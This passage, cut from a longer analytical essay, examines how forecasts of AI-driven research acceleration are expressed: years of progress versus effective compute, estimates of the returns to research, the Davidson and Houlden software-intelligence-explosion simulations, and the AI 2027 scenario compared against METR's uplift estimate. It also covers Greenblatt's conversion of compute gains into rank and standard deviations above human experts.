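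The polls measure speed, but the chain requires something closer to value. If the ratio between speed gains and value gains in METR's survey also held at Anthropic, a 12× gain in speed would be a gain in value of about 6× to 8×. That is still within Cotra's range of 4× to 9× but no longer matches the 10× figure for October.

The change in the polls is a harder test, because a constant exaggeration would partly cancel out. Reported uplift tripled between the spring poll and October. At a weight of 0.55, that should have raised overall progress from 1.8 times the old pace to 2.9 times, minus any slowdown from ideas becoming harder to find. METR's estimate for October was about 2 times, though it would not have been surprised by 3. Either ideas became harder to find very quickly, labor's weight is lower than Greenblatt thinks, or the emoji votes in October and the differently run spring poll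 measured different things.

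## Forecasts stated in years of progress

Forecasters often use years of progress to describe what would happen once AI does all the research by itself, the limiting case of researcher uplift. In the best-known forecast of this kind, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a roughly 60% chance that AI would then make more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

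### What "three years in one" assumes

The simulation starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so research labor jumps 900-fold. After that, compute stays constant, so all progress has to come from software.

Davidson and Houlden use a base rate of 10× effective compute a year and assume that half of that progress came from software and half from growth in compute. With compute fixed, all progress has to come from software, so a year of overall progress takes two normal years of software progress. "Three years in one" therefore means that software improves six times as fast as it used to, and "ten years in one" means twenty times as fast.

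They drew four uncertain quantities at random for each run:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| Returns to research, r (explained below) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Tenfold efficiency gains left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace from doubling research labor | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If software kept improving at the median speedup of 8×, it would make six normal years of progress in nine months, just inside the one-year limit. If software had supplied two-thirds of normal progress, three overall years would equal 4.5 software years, which would take less than seven months. If it had supplied one-third, they would equal nine software years and take more than 13 months. With the same simulated AI, the assumed share determines whether the forecast counts as three years of progress in one.

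The ten-year forecast depends more on how far software is from its limits. At 10× a year, ten years of progress requires a 10¹⁰-fold improvement in efficiency, which is impossible in runs with less room than that. Davidson and Houlden estimated the room partly by comparing AI training with human learning and partly by guessing how far human learning falls short of the ideal. They argued that the brain sees far too little data for its size, if the rule for balancing model size against data also applies to brains. James Tillman doubts this step. According to the Forethought podcast, the estimate implies an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years.

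### Effective compute and back

Three years at 10× a year is a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. The same increase equals fewer years if each year is assumed to bring more progress. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt counted a year of overall progress as about 15×, and Anthropic's old safety policy implied 35×.

| Increase in effective compute | Years at 10× | Years at 15× | Years at 35× |
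|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000× | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000× | 6.0 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| 10,000,000,000× | 10.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

Davidson and Houlden count a 1,000× increase as three years of progress, while Anthropic counted it as two. At Greenblatt's base rate, "more than three years" would require an increase of about 3,400×, so its probability would be below 60% even with the same simulations.

Estimates of a year of software progress also differ. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) chose a doubling every six months, or 4× a year, as a compromise between Epoch AI's pre-training estimate of about 2.7× a year and a faster one based on falling prices. Davidson and Houlden then cut the doubling time to three months, or 16× a year, because they measure software by the amount of research labor it can supply. They reasoned that more efficient training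 also produces smarter models, which are worth more than extra copies of the old ones.

### The returns to research

Whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump depends on r, the returns to research:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of cumulative research input

If software efficiency doubles each time researchers double the total work done on it, r is 1. Once AI does the research, doubling software efficiency also doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes less than a doubling of all past work, and the larger workforce finishes it sooner than the previous doubling. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes longer, and progress slows even though AI is improving itself.

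An online exchange between the commenter deep and Greenblatt contains a worked estimate from recent history. It assumes that software efficiency grew 3.5× a year, research labor 1.6× and compute 4×. Weighting labor at 60% and compute at 40% gives growth in total research input of about 2.3× a year. In a software intelligence explosion only labor grows, so the estimate multiplies the ratio by labor's weight:

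r = (ln 3.5 ÷ ln 2.3) × 0.6 ≈ 0.9

An r of 0.9 is just below the threshold at which AI progress would accelerate rather than fizzle out. But the exchange then treats labor efficiency as the square of algorithmic efficiency, because better models are worth more than extra copies, and this doubles r to 1.8. The historical data are the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on how algorithmic efficiency is converted into labor efficiency.

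The rate of software progress matters as much. Here is the same formula with other rates:

| Software progress per year | r, if labor efficiency equals algorithmic efficiency | r, if it equals the square |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 3.5× | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 10× | 1.7 | 3.3 |

In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, Anson Ho pointed out that earlier estimates of r relied on the 3× figure, while his own best guess is 10×. He expected the correction to raise r several-fold, but in this formula it only about doubles r, because the formula uses the logarithm of the rate. Ho also noted that software progress may have sped up recently. If so, the 10× figure applies to a shorter period than the older estimates cover, and research input would have to be measured over that same period.

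Scale-dependent innovations, by contrast, lower r, because the gains they brought through larger training runs would stop when compute stopped growing. If such gains account for half of the 10× on a logarithmic scale, research produced only √10, or about 3.2× a year, and r falls from 1.7 to 0.8.

Ho can't tell which correction is larger, because the evidence for scale-dependence comes from small experiments and better training data might not need more compute. Automated researchers might also find methods that work well at a fixed scale, though Ho suspects these are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, but still gives roughly a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold in a year.

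Ho wrote that existing models don't explicitly count growth in training compute as a source of software progress. Davidson and Houlden had made a rough allowance for it, as one of several adjustments to r:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition efficiency compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
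| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design methods for | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The allowance for scale, in the fifth row, is based on the gap between a 16-month doubling time for image recognition, which Hernandez and Brown measured at a fixed level of accuracy, and Epoch AI's 9-month estimate. Davidson has since argued that the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months.

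The second row is again the conversion from algorithms to labor. Without it, the later steps would bring r to about 0.6 instead of 1.2. In a check that counted only lower running costs, Davidson and Houlden got an r between 1 and 2, but they left out the reductions in the last three rows.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether one number can describe the feedback. In Tadepalli's model, more capable AI can take over more kinds of research task, while more efficient AI does more of the tasks it has already taken over. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress on one can't make up for too little on the other. Effective compute adds the two together, so a large gain in capability could hide a shortfall in efficiency. Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion 49% of the time. Uncertainty about the rate of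 efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in that result, more than uncertainty about all the other quantities combined.

### From METR's estimate to "five months ahead"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate its own development during 2027. It gives the speed of research at each stage as a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5, roughly what the project expected from an AI that could match the best programmers, means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in five weeks without AI. The comparison is with the same company at the same time, not with an earlier period. The multiplier covers only software, so if software supplies half of normal progress, a multiplier of 5 makes overall progress three times as fast.

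Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared this scenario with METR's findings at Anthropic. They converted METR's doubled pace, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, into a 1.7× speedup due to AI. "80% of the acceleration" can mean several things, however:

| Reading | If progress is 1.3× as fast | 2× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI's 80% of the increase to the old pace | 1.24 | 1.80 | 2.60 |
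| Give AI 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale (for example, 2^0.8) | 1.23 | 1.74 | 2.41 |
| Divide the current pace by the pace without AI | 1.23 | 1.67 | 2.14 |

The last two readings both round to 1.7. The bottom row best matches the meaning of a progress multiplier because it compares the same company with and without AI. The choice of reading hardly matters at METR's central estimate, but it would matter if progress were three times as fast, which METR would not have found surprising.

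Lifland and colleagues concluded that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This comparison of dates doesn't require equal steps on a capability scale, but it does require the 1.7× figure and the scenario's figures to measure the same thing. An overall speedup of 1.7× corresponds to a software speedup of 2.4× if software accounts for half of normal progress, and 2.05× if it accounts for two-thirds. The 1.7× figure also depends on all the assumptions behind METR's slope ratio, including the shape of the benchmark curves.

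The lead in months then depends on how fast the speedup grows in the scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that it grows by 0.1 a month. Reading the 80% as 1.8 instead of 1.67 would add a little over a month to the lead. Using 1.23, the low end of METR's range, instead of 1.7 would remove almost five months, which is the entire lead.

The project had reached nearly the opposite result with a different measure. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data in July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. At that pace, the world would be nearly four months behind the scenario fifteen months after its publication. The shift from four months behind to five months ahead by November mostly reflects switching from measuring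 outcomes to measuring acceleration.

Even the 65% depended on how the predictions were combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. The median prediction was at 84%. They considered the category averages more reliable.

The November result also reversed an earlier change in the project's model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project had pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years, mostly because of how it modeled automated research, not new data. It had come to expect smaller speedups before full automation, which METR's estimate contradicted. Even the most aggressive version of the model, from August 2026, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7× by November.

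Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their methods kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7× speedup, and half of those reached this point by February 2027. When they also required a speedup of only 1.2× in May 2026, the date moved later because the simulated speedup then grew more slowly. These estimates are fragile because they rely on the few runs that were very unlikely under the model. Such a filter can select runs with extreme settings when the real problem is that the model is wrong, and Lifland and colleagues were still investigating why its forecast had missed.

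The forecast's other methods rely less on METR's ratio. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. So most of the forecast would still hold if the 1.7× were modestly wrong, though staff reports have problems of their own.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was less bullish than the AI Futures Project. METR's report persuaded him that a given rise in capability adds more research labor than he had thought, since Anthropic's models had gained only about two years of progress on the index while the labor they supplied rose sharply. But he found little evidence about whether compute for experiments would limit a much larger speedup, since doubling a company's pace doesn't show that it could go ten times as fast.

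### What a year of progress buys

Even if forecasters agreed on the number of years of progress, they would know little about what the resulting AI could do. Davidson and Houlden offer past models as a guide. Going from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT took three years, and going from there to o3 took about three more. But their forecast starts with AI that already matches expert researchers, and no past model shows what three years of progress beyond that would look like.

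Greenblatt tried to translate effective compute into ability. He estimates that, after full automation, each tenfold increase in effective compute gives a company 3 times as many AI workers, makes them 1.25 times as fast, and improves their rank among human professionals 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best in a field to 100th. He compares an AI that already ranks first to the best person from many copies of Earth.

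His median forecast for the first year after full automation was a million-fold increase, which he equated with about five years of progress. He started from 20,000 AI workers, each running at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth-best human researcher. A million-fold increase would turn them into about 20 million workers at 200 times human speed, with ranks improved about 100 million-fold.

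Greenblatt suspected that rank was the wrong scale for abilities far above the human range, and preferred standard deviations, which measure distance from the average relative to the usual spread. By that measure he expected about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase. The two scales disagree about which steps are equal, as his example of a profession with two million members shows:

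| Standard deviations above the median | Approximate rank | Improvement in rank from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 300,000 | 3× |
| 2 | 50,000 | 6× |
| 3 | 2,700 | 19× |
| 4 | 63 | 43× |

If each year of progress adds the same number of standard deviations, the factor by which an AI's rank improves grows each year, so holding that factor constant means later years add fewer standard deviations. Greenblatt thought rank might work better near the top of the human range and standard deviations beyond it. His example was Go, where he thought the best program anyone could build would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, although it might have only 1,000 to 100 million times the effective compute of the first program to beat the human champion. Assuming a constant yearly factor of improvement in rank would have led to a prediction of a smaller lead.

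The figure of 1.2 is also uncertain. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. Comparisons of successive reasoning models on programming and mathematics contests also gave about one standard deviation per tenfold increase. Estimates were higher when based on a training curve for the Go program AlphaGo Zero (two to four) or the link between brain size and IQ (two to six). A million-fold increase could therefore add from 6 to 36 standard deviations, although Greenblatt used about 7.

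Being far better than people also doesn't help equally with every kind of work. Greenblatt noted that some kinds may have steep diminishing returns, so an AI six standard deviations above the best human might do them only slightly better. Davidson and Houlden assume each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capability as much as it has recently. They acknowledge this could be too optimistic, for instance if AI has to use a lot of compute to generate good training data, or too pessimistic if someone finds methods that scale better.

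Greenblatt also proposed measuring progress by how long AI takes to cross part of the human range, instead of by effective compute. Suppose AI goes from the level of a company's median researcher to that of its best few in two years at the normal pace. Five more years of progress would carry it 2.5 times that gap beyond the best few. If AI was already speeding up research, the calendar time understates the size of the gap. Suppose AI crossed the gap in one calendar year while progress was three times as fast as normal. The gap was then worth three years, so five more years of progress would cover about 1.7 gaps, not the five predicted without the adjustment.

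Davidson and Houlden used the rank conversion to restate *AI 2027* in years of progress. In the scenario, AI takes eight months to go from matching the best programmers to exceeding the best human researcher at the company by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one. They estimated this as a 100 million-fold improvement in rank and converted it to a million-fold increase in effective compute, or six years of progress. At Greenblatt's rate of 15× a year, it would be five. Restating a forecast this way helps to compare it with another, but the six years come from the conversion and not from the scenario, which specifies the eight months and the two abilities.

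### Naming abilities instead

That is a reason to forecast the abilities themselves. The AI Futures Project now defines milestones by what a company would choose to do. For example, an Automated Coder is an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Readers can understand this definition without a base rate, and people who disagree about how many years of progress the milestone represents can still agree on whether it has happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade *AI 2027* because they had filled it with concrete predictions.

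Milestones have drawbacks too. No company is likely to fire its engineers as an experiment, so an observer has to judge what the company would prefer. Milestones also don't indicate how quickly one ability will follow another, which people preparing safeguards may need to know.

Models that forecast calendar dates often still use these units internally. To forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive, the AI Futures Project first estimates how much effective compute it would take. It originally did this by extending the trend in METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether horizons grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, which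 makes forecasts differ greatly. The project now prefers to extend the measured speedup of software engineers, and also looks at revenue. A wrong conversion can still produce a wrong date, but the date can eventually be checked against what happens.

Some forecasts predict both an amount of progress and a specific capability. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts that automated research will "compress" a great deal of progress into a single year, and that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Readers can check the prediction about experts in 2030, but they could argue indefinitely about how much progress the year contained. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expected progress to be faster in 2026 than in 2025, measured in effective compute or something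 like the ECI. The title makes a narrower claim, that AI can often complete very large software tasks whose results are easy to check, and readers can test it by giving an AI such tasks.
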